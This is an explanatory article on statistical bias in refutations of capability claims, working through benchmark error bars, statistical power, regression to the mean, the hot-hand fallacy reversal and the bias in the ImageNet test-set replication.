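# Statistical Biases in Refutations of AI Capability Claims

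## Claims, refutations and the statistics both depend on

A capability claim is a published statement, backed by measurements, that an AI system can do something or has improved by some amount. In a refutation, other researchers argue that the claim is wrong, or that the effect comes from the way it was measured. Sometimes a re-analysis of the refutation's own data and method then reveals a bias, meaning that the refuters' key number tends to be off in one particular direction. How much of the original claim still holds depends on the size of that bias.

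The classic case comes from basketball. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky concluded in 1985 that the "hot hand", a shooter's run of form, was an illusion. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found a bias in their main measure and reversed the conclusion. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, then found firm evidence of streaks in only one of the 26 shooters. In computer vision, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied a rebuilt test set on which image classifiers had done much worse than on the original. Their paper, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in how the builders had picked the new images. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Schaeffer and colleagues replied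 in 2023 that the choice of score had produced the sudden jumps in ability, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes the scores used in that reply.

### Bias and noise

An estimator is a rule that uses data to approximate an unknown number. For example, the fraction of heads in ten coin flips estimates the coin's chance of landing heads. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in ten flips only about a quarter of the time, so the estimate is often wrong, such as 0.7 when seven flips land heads. This variation from one sample to the next is called noise. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average over many repeated samples and the true value. Averaging the estimates from more samples reduces noise but does not change bias.

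Suppose a model can correctly answer 70% of a large pool of questions, and its evaluators draw 100 of them. One draw might give 66 right answers and another 73, but the average over many draws is 70. If the evaluators then reread only the questions the model got wrong and strike out a third of them as badly worded, an average of 70 right answers remain out of 90 questions, and the score rises to about 78%. Drawing 10,000 questions instead of 100 would not bring it back down. This is selection bias, which arises when the choice of data to analyse depends on the outcomes. Sceptics who reread only the right answers and struck out a third of those would instead report about 61%.

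Some biases shrink as the sample grows, and statisticians call them finite-sample biases. If heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, a fair coin's variance, the average squared distance from the true mean, is 0.25. The obvious way to estimate it from two flips is to average their squared distances from their own mean. This gives 0 for two heads or two tails and 0.25 for one of each, so the estimate averages 0.125, half the true value. With 100 flips, it is only 1% too low on average. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the number of flips, removes the bias, and Miller (2024) does this in the formulas for testing AI models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

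### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. An accuracy of p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score typically lands from its long-run value. At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. On 400 questions it is 2 points, because halving the error takes four times as many questions.

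The formula treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, and the score as an estimate of the model's ability, which is its average over the whole pool. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" on the wider pool. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The questions must also be drawn independently. In a reading test called DROP, many questions share one passage, and when Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave.

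A model's score varies between runs on the same questions, since models choose their words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents (models that can operate software tools) ten times each on 500 programming tasks. The same agent's score shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. One agent averaged 31.4% and ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. Runs still differed at a setting that in theory removes the random choice of words. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run could easily be due to chance.

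In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts late flights, and each of six pairings of agent and model was run 52 times. The score was the chance that the finished program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. Its typical run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 spread between the six pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

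Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions the evaluators sampled and a part that comes from randomness in the model's answers, and rerunning the benchmark reduces only the second. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of AIME 2025, a mathematics test of 30 questions that one widely used index runs ten times. If the 300 answers are treated as answers to 300 different questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy appears to be 2.3 points. But it can be as high as 7.3 points, the figure for 30 questions, if the model always solves some questions and never solves the others. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) found that, on a coding benchmark, repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 23%, and that 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

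These calculations don't detect contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training data and can raise its score above its actual ability. To guard against this, NIST now tests models on data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Null models and null results

To decide whether a result needs explaining, one has to know what chance alone would produce. A null model explicitly describes how the data would look if the effect in question did not exist. For a coin, the natural null model is that it is fair and that no flip affects the next. The American Statistical Association, in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a coin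 lands heads eight times in ten, the p-value is the probability that a fair coin would land heads eight or more times. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten flips, 56 have eight heads or more, so the p-value is 56/1,024, or about 0.055. This is not the probability that the coin is fair. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, so this result is slightly short of significance.

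A p-value depends on the whole null model, including assumptions that nobody writes down. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that a p-value may be small because the effect is real, but also because somebody broke the study's protocol or chose to publish the result for its small p-value. A large p-value can mislead for similar reasons. If the null model is wrong, as when a critic expects a biased estimator to average out at the true value, the test compares the data with the wrong benchmark.

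A confidence interval gives a range of values, whereas a significance test assesses a single value. For a large enough sample, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so a model with 80 right answers out of 100 gets an interval of about 72% to 88%. The 95% describes the method, which over many studies would produce intervals containing the true value 95% of the time if every assumption behind it held.

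Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If two models with true accuracies of 80% and 85% are each tested on a separate set of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points, which is larger than the difference, and the test has only about a 15% chance of reaching significance. Miller works through a design that needs fewer questions, in which both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Even with this design, detecting a 3-point gap 80% of the time takes about 969 questions.

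This is why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". About 85 out of 100 such studies of those two models would report no significant difference, even though one model is 5 points better. If a study observed exactly the true gap, its interval would run from about −5.5 to +15.5 points, which includes both zero and an improvement three times as large as the real one. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding, which enrolled 100 patients although the reported calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that its investigators thought worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the interval allowed for differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

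Several nonsignificant results do not show that an effect is absent either, because together they can be evidence for it. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five reached significance, but all 24 trials combined showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Greenland and colleagues calculate that five studies with p = 0.10 each give a combined p of 0.01.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares benchmarks whose scores AI companies publicize with benchmarks whose scores they do not, to see whether the companies tune their models for the publicized tests. It concludes that the results "do not provide statistically significant evidence" of tuning, a careful wording that leaves open how much tuning the comparison could have missed. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, finds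 that people who see confidence intervals make fewer flat statements that an effect is present or absent, but still tend to be too sure that the interval contains the true value.

### Regression to the mean

If you flip 100 fair coins ten times each and keep those with eight or more heads, you will keep five or six coins on average, with a mean of 8.2 heads. If you flip those coins ten more times each, they will average five heads. The average falls even though the coins haven't changed, because you selected them for lucky results, which have no effect on later flips.

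Regression to the mean is the general form of this. Things picked for an extreme noisy measurement tend to be less extreme when measured again. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* explains that this happens whenever two measurements of the same things correlate imperfectly. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, after noticing that tall parents had children who were on average shorter than themselves, and short parents had taller ones. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, it is easy to mistake regression to the mean for the effect of a programme. Patients who enrol when their costs are unusually high will tend to cost less the next year even if the programme does nothing.

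Coins selected for a high first score do not always fall all the way back to the average of the whole pile. If half the fair coins are replaced with coins that land heads 70% of the time, about 22 coins pass the first round, 19 of them weighted. Those 22 average 8.4 heads in the first round and about 6.8 in the second, while the whole pile averages 6.0. A critic who saw only the fall from 8.4 to 6.8 might dismiss the first result as a fluke, even though most of the selected coins are weighted, and an enthusiast who saw only the 8.4 would overrate them. The same thing can happen when someone picks AI models or test questions for their high first scores and then measures them again.

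### Three questions for a disputed refutation

Once a re-analysis finds a bias, the next questions are which way it pushes, how large it is relative to the reported effect, and what remains of the effect after correction. Direction comes first because a bias can also favour the original claim, in which case the refutation was stronger than reported. The bias and the effect have to be compared in the same units, since a half-point bias hardly matters to a 12-point drop but accounts for half of a 1-point drop.

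Classifiers scored 11.7 points lower on the rebuilt image test than on the original. Engstrom and colleagues identified a bias that had made the new images harder than their builders intended, and it accounted for about 8 of those points. The drop that remained after correction, 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, is probably real.

Finding a bias in a refutation does not prove the original claim. Suppose somebody says that a coin is weighted because it landed heads eight times in ten, and a critic flips it again with a counter that skips some of the heads. Exposing the faulty counter invalidates the critic's result, but the evidence for the claim is still only eight heads in ten, with a p-value of 0.055. Whether the coin is weighted is as uncertain as it was before the critic's test. Simonsohn (2020) takes this position on basketball in *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*,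 where he calls Miller and Sanjurjo's discovery of the bias brilliant but explains why he still believes that the hot hand is a fallacy.

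## The hot hand: how a refutation was reversed, and how far

In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested the common belief among players, coaches and fans that a shooter who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one.

### The 1985 experiment

The psychologists first measured belief in the hot hand by asking 100 fans at Cornell and Stanford to imagine a player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% of the shots he took right after a hit and 42% of those right after a miss, a gap of 19 points.

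They then looked for such a gap in real shooting. Records of professional games, covering nine players each from the Philadelphia 76ers and the Boston Celtics, showed none. But game records are a poor test, as Miller and Sanjurjo explain. Defenders have good reason to guard a player more closely once he has made a few shots, and the 76ers did shoot worse after several hits. This drop disappeared in later studies that controlled even partly for defensive pressure and shot location. Free throws are unguarded, but they usually come in pairs, and making one is only a weak sign that a player is hot.

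The psychologists' main evidence was therefore a controlled experiment with 26 players from Cornell's men's and women's teams. For each player, they found a distance from which he or she made about half of all shots. The player then took 100 shots from that distance, moving to a new spot after each one, though three players took only 90, 75 and 50. Before every shot, the shooter and an observer each placed a small bet on whether it would go in.

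For each player, the psychologists compared the hit rate after at least three straight hits with the hit rate after at least three straight misses. A hot hand should make the first rate higher. The two rates averaged .49 and .45 across players, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .49). The psychologists concluded that shooting resembles coin tossing and that belief in the hot hand is "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". Most researchers agreed for the next three decades.

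The test assumed that players without a hot hand would show an average difference of zero. That assumption seems obvious, but it is wrong.

### Eight sequences of three flips

Suppose you flip a fair coin three times, and whenever you get a head you write down the result of the next flip. You then work out the proportion of heads among the flips you wrote down. There are eight equally likely sequences.

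| Sequence | Flips written down | Proportion of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

TTT and TTH give you nothing to write down, so they drop out. The proportions for the other six sequences average (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%, even though the coin is fair and the flips are independent. If you instead count all the flips in the middle column together, four of the eight are heads.

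The two answers differ because they average over different units. The first gives every sequence equal weight, so the two heads in HHH together count as much as the single tail in HTT. Three of the four tails are alone in their sequences and count fully, while three of the four heads share a sequence with another written-down flip and count half. The total weight is 3.5 for tails and 2.5 for heads, so the average is 2.5/6, or 5/12. The second gives every flip equal weight, which removes the bias.

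Miller and Sanjurjo call this the streak selection bias. It affected the 1985 experiment because the psychologists calculated a hit rate within each player's sequence of 100 shots and then averaged over players, as in the first method.

### The general result

The bias is not peculiar to very short sequences. Take n independent trials, each with the same probability p of success, and write down every trial that comes right after k successes in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo prove that, whenever n is at least 3 and k at most n − 2, the expected proportion of successes among the written-down trials is strictly less than p. (The expectation covers only sequences with at least one such trial.)

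The proof starts by picking one of the written-down trials at random. The probability that it is a success equals the expected proportion, so it is enough to show that the pick favours failures. With three flips again, suppose the first is a head, so the second goes on the list. If the second is a tail, it is the only flip on the list and you are certain to pick it. If it is a head, the third flip joins the list and you pick the second only half the time. So if you picked the second flip, it is twice as likely to be a tail as a head, and its probability of being a head is 1/3. The third flip is the last, so its result cannot add anything to the list, and if you picked it, its probability of being a head is still 1/2. You are equally likely to pick either flip, so the probability that your pick is a head is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

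The same argument applies to longer sequences. A failure on the list ends the streak and keeps the next k trials off the list, while a success puts the next trial on it. A failure therefore tends to share the list with fewer other trials, so a random pick from the list is more likely to land on a given failure than on a given success.

For streaks of one, there is an exact formula. If a player made n₁ of n shots, the expected hit rate on shots that follow a hit is (n₁ − 1)/(n − 1). This is the chance of drawing a hit from a bag that holds all the player's shots after someone has taken one hit out. For a player with 50 hits in 100 shots, it is 49/99, or 49.5%. Averaging over the possible numbers of hits gives the expected proportion in terms of p and n alone:

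[p − (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/n] × n/(n − 1) ÷ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

With p = 1/2 and n = 3, this is 5/12. For streaks of one, the 1985 measure, the hit rate after hits minus the hit rate after misses, has an expected value of −1/(n − 1) for a player with no hot hand, whatever the value of p. The rate after hits comes out too low and the rate after misses too high, so subtracting one from the other adds the errors.

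For longer streaks the bias is larger and has no simple formula. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Supplement to "Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?"*, separate two causes. The first is the missing hit in the bag, which they show is the same mechanism as Berkson's bias, a classic selection effect in medical statistics. Suppose two diseases are unrelated and each affects half the population, and a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. Patients with the first disease will be less likely to have the second than patients without it, because people with neither disease are never admitted. The second cause is that long streaks overlap. If a player makes five shots in a row and then misses, the fourth hit, the fifth hit and the miss all follow at least three hits.

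Ritzwoller and Romano simulated the 1985 measure for a player who makes each shot with probability 1/2 and takes 100 shots. They also checked how often a 5% significance test that ignores the bias would wrongly detect a hot hand.

| Streak length | Average difference with no hot hand | False alarms in a "5%" test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 points | 3.9% |
| 2 | −3.2 points | 2.9% |
| 3 | −8.0 points | 2.0% |
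| 4 | −17.7 points | 1.0% |

A test that raises fewer false alarms than its stated rate also misses more real effects. For a 50% shooter, Ritzwoller and Romano's approximation to the bias simplifies to −(2ᵏ − 1)/n, where k is the streak length and n is the number of shots. Each extra hit in the streak therefore roughly doubles the bias, and doubling the number of shots roughly halves it. For streaks of three, the approximation gives −7 percentage points for 100 shots and −17.5 for 40. The exact figures are −8 and −20.

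### Correcting the 1985 result

A consistent 50% shooter taking 100 shots should therefore show a difference of −8 points, not zero. The Cornell players averaged +4, 12 points higher than consistent shooters would. The bias had worked against finding a hot hand, and it was twice as large as the difference the psychologists had observed. When Miller and Sanjurjo shifted every player's result upward by 8 points and repeated the original test, the result became significant at the 5% level.

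Not every player hit the target of 50%, however. Their hit rates ranged from 25% to 61%, and the three who took fewer shots had a larger bias. Miller and Sanjurjo therefore calculated each player's bias from that player's own hit rate and number of shots. One man's difference rose from −7 points to +2, and another's, based on only 50 shots, rose from +7 to +24. One woman never took a shot after three hits in a row, so she had no difference to correct. Among the other 25 players, the average difference rose from +3 to +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 points better than the median one.

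After the correction, 19 of the 25 players leaned towards streakiness, up from 15 before it. Five were significantly streaky when tested individually, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The result does not depend entirely on defining a streak as at least three hits in a row. The average is +5.4 points (standard error 3) with a minimum of two hits and +10 (standard error 6.9) with a minimum of four, though the latter falls just short of significance.

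The streak selection bias comes from averaging over players, so pooling all 2,515 shots, as with the eight flips, makes it negligible. But pooling introduces another bias in the opposite direction. If two players take the same number of shots, and one has a 60% chance of making every shot while the other has a 40% chance, the better player takes most of the shots that follow three hits and the worse player takes most of those that follow three misses. The pooled hit rates would be about 55% and 45%, a difference of 11 points even though neither player has a hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo's pooled estimate was +17 points. When they allowed for differences between players, which brings back the streak selection bias, and then corrected for that bias, they got +13.9 (standard error 5.8), close to the player-by-player figure.

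Gilovich replied that the study's samples were fairly large, so he did not think the bias changed the original conclusions. The post *gilovich doubles hot hand denial* (2017), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls this a mathematical error, because the bias is large in sequences of realistic length. It also gives a second reason why the 1985 method would miss a real hot hand. Making the last few shots is only a noisy sign of being hot, since an ordinary shooter will sometimes make three in a row by luck and a hot one will sometimes miss. The shots after three hits therefore mix hot and ordinary shooting, which dilutes the measured effect. Miller and Sanjurjo simulated players who switch between a normal and a hot state, and found that the 1985 measure understated the size of the hot hand by much more than 8 points, so they regard +13 as a conservative estimate.

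### The permutation test

The correction above relies on a calculated value for the bias. A permutation test avoids this by comparing a player's shots with rearrangements of the same shots. If the player has a fixed chance of making every shot, every rearrangement is equally likely.

Suppose a player takes six shots, making the first three and missing the last three (HHHMMM). For simplicity, we use streaks of one and compare the hit rate after a hit with the hit rate after a miss. Three shots follow a hit, and two of those are hits. Two shots follow a miss, and neither is a hit. The difference is 2/3 − 0, or about +67 percentage points.

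Next, we calculate the same difference for each of the 20 possible orders of three hits and three misses. The differences average −1/(6 − 1), or −20 percentage points, as the formula for streaks of one predicts. Because the benchmark distribution already contains this bias, no separate correction is needed.

Finally, we count the rearrangements whose difference is at least as large as the real one. Only HHHMMM itself and MMMHHH reach +67 points, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Six shots are too few for even a perfect split into a hot half and a cold half to be significant.

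With 50 hits in 100 shots there are more than 10²⁹ possible orders, so researchers usually approximate the full set by shuffling the shots at random many times. To test a group, they shuffle each player's shots separately, which preserves differences in skill between players, and then average the results. Ritzwoller and Romano prove that, for this null model, only tests based on reordering the shots have exactly their stated false-alarm rate.

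Miller and Sanjurjo's permutation tests agreed with their corrected estimates. The average difference was significant at the 1% level, and again five players showed significant streakiness.

### The replications

Two later studies had seemed to confirm the 1985 result, but both used the same biased measure. Avugos, Bar-Eli and colleagues (2013) repeated the Cornell experiment with Olympic players who took 40 shots each. The players made about 52% of shots after three hits and 54% after three misses, a difference of −2 points. With only 40 shots, the bias is −20 points, so the Miller and Sanjurjo correction turns −2 into +18. That figure is fragile because it comes almost entirely from the correction, which assumes that the players hit the 50% target. Miller and Sanjurjo could not check it player by player because the experimenters declined to share the raw data. In a second version of the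 experiment, in which players rated their confidence before each shot, the correction changed the difference from −9 to +11.

The other replication, by Koehler and Conley in 2003, found no hot hand in four years of data from the NBA's annual three-point contest, where players shoot from fixed spots with no defenders. Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years of data, which included 33 players with at least 100 shots. The corrected average was +8 percentage points, and eight of the players were significantly streaky on their own.

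Miller and Sanjurjo also cite two controlled studies with fewer players but many more shots from each. A 1979 study of six shooters, with 540 shots each, gave a corrected average of +7 points. Their own study of eight shooters, with more than 900 shots each, gave +4. All five corrected averages are positive, but the two studies with the most shots per player produced the two smallest estimates, and the study with the fewest produced the largest. The players and settings differ too much for a firm conclusion, but this pattern is a reason for caution about treating the Cornell figure of +13 as typical.

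### One streaky shooter and too few shots

Five of 25 players were significantly streaky, which suggests that at least some of them really are, but does not identify which. Ritzwoller and Romano applied a stricter test, designed to keep the chance of even one false positive among all 26 players at 5%. For any player to pass, the smallest p-value in the group must be below about 0.002. Only one player, labelled Shooter 109, passed consistently.

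He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. In a permutation test with streaks of one, only about one shuffle in 10,000 was as streaky as his real sequence. The 1985 paper noted his result but said that one significant result among 26 players might be luck. Luck is a poor explanation at that p-value, since the chance that any of 26 consistent shooters would look as streaky is about 0.3%.

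Ritzwoller and Romano then tested the whole group in eight ways. They used streaks of one to four and compared the hit rate after hits with either the hit rate after misses or the player's overall rate. Four of the eight tests were significant. Without Shooter 109, only one was, and they concluded that the evidence for streakiness in the experiment is limited to him.

This conclusion is slightly too strong. The test that remained significant compares shots after three hits with shots after three misses, which is the comparison at the centre of the dispute. Removing Shooter 109 from Miller and Sanjurjo's table lowers the average corrected difference only from about 13 points to about 11. One significant result out of eight related tests is weak evidence, but the average among the other players still favours a hot hand.

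Ritzwoller and Romano's second objection, that the experiments are too small, is harder to answer. They suppose that half of all players are streaky, and that a streaky player's hit rate rises by 3.8 percentage points after three hits and falls by the same amount after three misses. They chose 3.8 because it is half the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of shooting accuracy among NBA players, and they consider the scenario a generous upper limit on what is realistic. Their formula implies that a test would need roughly 17,000 shots to detect this much streakiness 80% of the time. The Cornell experiment, with about 2,500 shots, had only about a 25% chance of detecting it. The largest of the four experiments they examined had about 8,400 shots, and none had adequate power for streaks of three.

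Low power also affects how to read the significant results. In this scenario, half the players show a difference of 7.6 points and the rest show none, so the average difference is 3.8 points. With a standard error of 4.7 points, an estimate has to reach nearly 8 points to be significant even in a one-sided test, so if the scenario is right, any significant estimate from the Cornell data is at least twice the true value. But if Miller and Sanjurjo are right that noise dilutes the measure, the true effect could be larger than 13 points. Ritzwoller and Romano think the data cannot support a strong claim that the hot hand is small or that it is large.

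### Do people overestimate the hot hand?

The 1985 paper claimed that the hot hand does not exist and that people see more of it than there is. Simonsohn accepts that Miller and Sanjurjo undermined the first claim but argues that the second still holds and is more important for psychology. People can overestimate a hot hand that does exist. For example, a player's hit rate might rise from 45% to 50% after a few hits while fans think it rises to 60%.

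His first piece of evidence comes from free throws. Fans in the 1985 survey expected a 70% free-throw shooter to make 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss, an 8-point difference. Simonsohn reads later studies, which had much larger samples than the original nine players, as showing a true difference of 0 to 2 points. Free throws come in pairs, so there are no overlapping streaks and the bias does not arise. Miller and Sanjurjo consider free throws a poor test of the hot hand because a single made shot is weak evidence of whether a player is hot. Simonsohn replies that this makes them a good test of the belief in the hot hand, because if there is little reason to expect streaks in free throws, people who expect them are mistaken.

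The second piece of evidence is the betting in the Cornell experiment. Making one shot had a correlation of .40 with predicting a hit on the next, but only .05 with actually making it. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect match.) In the replication with Olympic players, the correlations were .45 and .06. To see how extreme a correlation of .40 would be, Simonsohn simulated a player who shoots like the least accurate player in the NBA after a miss, improves with each hit, and after three in a row shoots like the most accurate. Even this unrealistically streaky player had an average correlation of only .17 between one shot and the next.

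Simonsohn showed Miller and Sanjurjo a draft of his article and published the two objections they still had after discussing it with him. The first is that the 1985 claim, as its writers and many later researchers understood it, was that people see a hot hand that does not exist, not that they overestimate a real one. On this reading, any real hot hand refutes the claim.

Their second objection is that bets say little about the probabilities that people have in mind. In the Cornell experiment, a high bet won 5 cents or lost 4, and a low bet won 2 cents or lost 1. The high bet is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of a hit is above 50%. A player who thinks that the chance is 49.9% after a miss and 50.1% after a hit could switch from low to high every time, and the bets would look like a strong belief in the hot hand. Simonsohn has three answers:

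- In practice, people tend to match their predictions to the probabilities. If they think that something has a 60% chance, they predict it about 60% of the time.
- If people did switch sharply at 50%, most changes in belief would not show up in their bets. A rise from 35% to 45%, for example, would leave them betting low.
- The correlation was strong for all the players, including those whose hit rates were far from 50%, for whom a tiny change in belief should not have mattered.

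The third answer is the most convincing because it uses the data to test the objection. But it does not show how large the players' overestimate was, because nobody asked them for probabilities.

Miller and Sanjurjo also present evidence that people can detect real streakiness. The original analysis of the bets tested each bettor separately, which left it with little power. Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bettors and found that players' shooting percentage was about 7 percentage points higher when bettors had predicted a hit. In their own experiment, semi-professional players who had not seen the test shots ranked their teammates by how much each one improved after three hits in a row, and the rankings agreed well with the results. But people who can tell which players are streakier can still exaggerate how streaky players are overall.

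The post *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), also on Gelman's blog, reaches a verdict similar to Simonsohn's. According to the post, two of the 1985 paper's three findings remain valid at some level: people see streaks in random sequences, and there is convincing evidence that fans greatly overrate the hot hand.

Ritzwoller and Romano are less sure. They could find no measurement of people's beliefs that matches what the shooting experiments measure. The fans' answers concerned an imaginary player, and the questions may have suggested to them that a hit affects the next shot. The teammates' rankings used an arbitrary scale from −3 to 3, which does not translate into percentage points. They propose a new experiment in which an observer states the probability of a hit before every shot and earns more for accurate probabilities. The difference between the average probabilities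 stated after hits and after misses could then be compared directly with the difference in hit rates, if the experiment had enough shots to measure both.

The correction undermines the claim that there is no hot hand. At least one Cornell player was almost certainly streaky, and the average effect among the rest is uncertain but probably above zero. The correction barely affects the claim that people overestimate the hot hand, because the evidence for that claim mostly concerns what happens after a single shot. With 100 shots per player, the bias in that case is about one percentage point, or .01 in the correlation, which cannot account for the gap between .40 and .05. Defending the fans' judgement therefore requires challenging what the bets and the survey are taken to show about their beliefs, and Simonsohn still disagrees with Miller and Sanjurjo on that point.

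## Replicated test sets: how noisy matching made new images harder

A dispute in computer vision followed nearly the same course as the one over the hot hand. It concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by class, with 1,000 classes in all. Researchers score image classifiers by the share of ImageNet's 50,000 test images they label correctly. By 2019, researchers had been using scores on those images to choose between designs for almost ten years. This creates a risk of overfitting, where a design scores well because it suits those particular images and not because it recognises objects better. To test whether the scores would hold up, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

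### The rebuilt test set

The team collected candidate photos from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. They then showed crowd workers grids of 48 photos, each with the name of a class, and asked them to tick every photo that contained an object of that class. At least ten workers saw each grid. A photo's selection frequency is the share of workers who ticked it. The grids also contained photos from the original test set, so the team could measure selection frequencies for both the original and the candidate photos.

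Clear photos have high selection frequencies and are easier for classifiers, so a fair comparison needs new photos with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues call this step statistic matching and compare it to repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease with patients of similar ages. For each class, the builders drew ten candidates in proportions set by the original photos. If 40% of the original goldfish photos had selection frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones had to come from that range. The match looked good, with an average selection frequency of 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original.

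Every classifier nevertheless did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random sampling of 10,000 images could account for about one point of that.

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old images. The ranking of the models barely changed, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that there was little sign of overfitting, but noted that they could not rule out a kind that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

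Their leading explanation was that the new images were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in how people had annotated them. They supported it with two more test sets, made of images from the same candidate pool with higher selection frequencies.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | – |
| New, matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
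| New, each photo at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| New, highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy clearly depended on selection frequency, but the builders could not explain why photos selected less often were harder. The table also shows that models were much less accurate on the matched set than on the original, even though the matched set had a slightly higher average selection frequency.

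### Why a matched photo was worse than its reading

The share of ten workers who accept a photo is a noisy estimate of the share of all workers who would. If 60% of all workers would accept a photo, at least eight out of ten will accept it about one time in six. The errors average out to zero for any given photo, but selecting photos by their estimates introduces bias.

If a photo from the original test set and one from the Flickr candidates each got eight ticks out of ten, the Flickr photo is worse on average. The Flickr pool is full of mediocre search results, so a photo there with eight ticks is quite likely to be a mediocre one that got more ticks than it usually would. The original photos had already passed a quality filter when ImageNet's creators chose them, so one with eight ticks is more likely to be a good photo that two workers happened not to tick. This is regression to the mean,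 with a lower mean for the Flickr photos.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A are rigged to always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. You flip every coin ten times and, to match pile B to pile A, keep only the coins from B that landed heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will do this. The coins you keep have the same record as the rigged ones, but if you flip them ten more times, they will average five heads.

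Nobody could have found the bias by rechecking the original readings, because the builders had chosen the new photos so that their readings would match. The average of those readings was therefore bound to look right. In the coin analogy, rechecking the first ten flips would still show ten heads. Only new flips, or flips that played no part in the selection, can show the difference. The same would be true of new test sets for language models if their builders matched new questions to old ones on noisy difficulty ratings.

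### How much of the pool gets through

Engstrom and colleagues give a simple model in which the size of the effect can be calculated exactly. Let s be a photo's true selection frequency, the share of workers who would select it if the number of workers were unlimited. In the candidate pool, s follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β. In the original test set, the parameters are α + 1 and β. This distribution results from choosing photos from the pool with probability proportional to s, so a photo with s = 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one with s = 0.4.

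If the builders match on readings from n workers, the new set has this distribution:

n/(n + α + β) × (original distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (candidate pool)

Matching on noisy readings favours photos in proportion to ns + α, not s, so the new set is a blend of what the builders wanted and the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and n = 10, the weight is 10s + 2. The photo with s = 0.8 has a weight of 10 and the one with s = 0.4 has a weight of 6, so the first is about 1.7 times as likely to be included, rather than twice as likely. The constant 2 is the same for every photo, however poor, so it adds an unfiltered share of the pool to the new set.

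With these values, 10/14 (71%) of the new set follows the intended distribution and 4/14 (29%) follows the pool. The mean frequency is 0.600 for the original photos and 0.500 for the pool, so the new set's mean is 0.71 × 0.600 + 0.29 × 0.500, or about 0.571.

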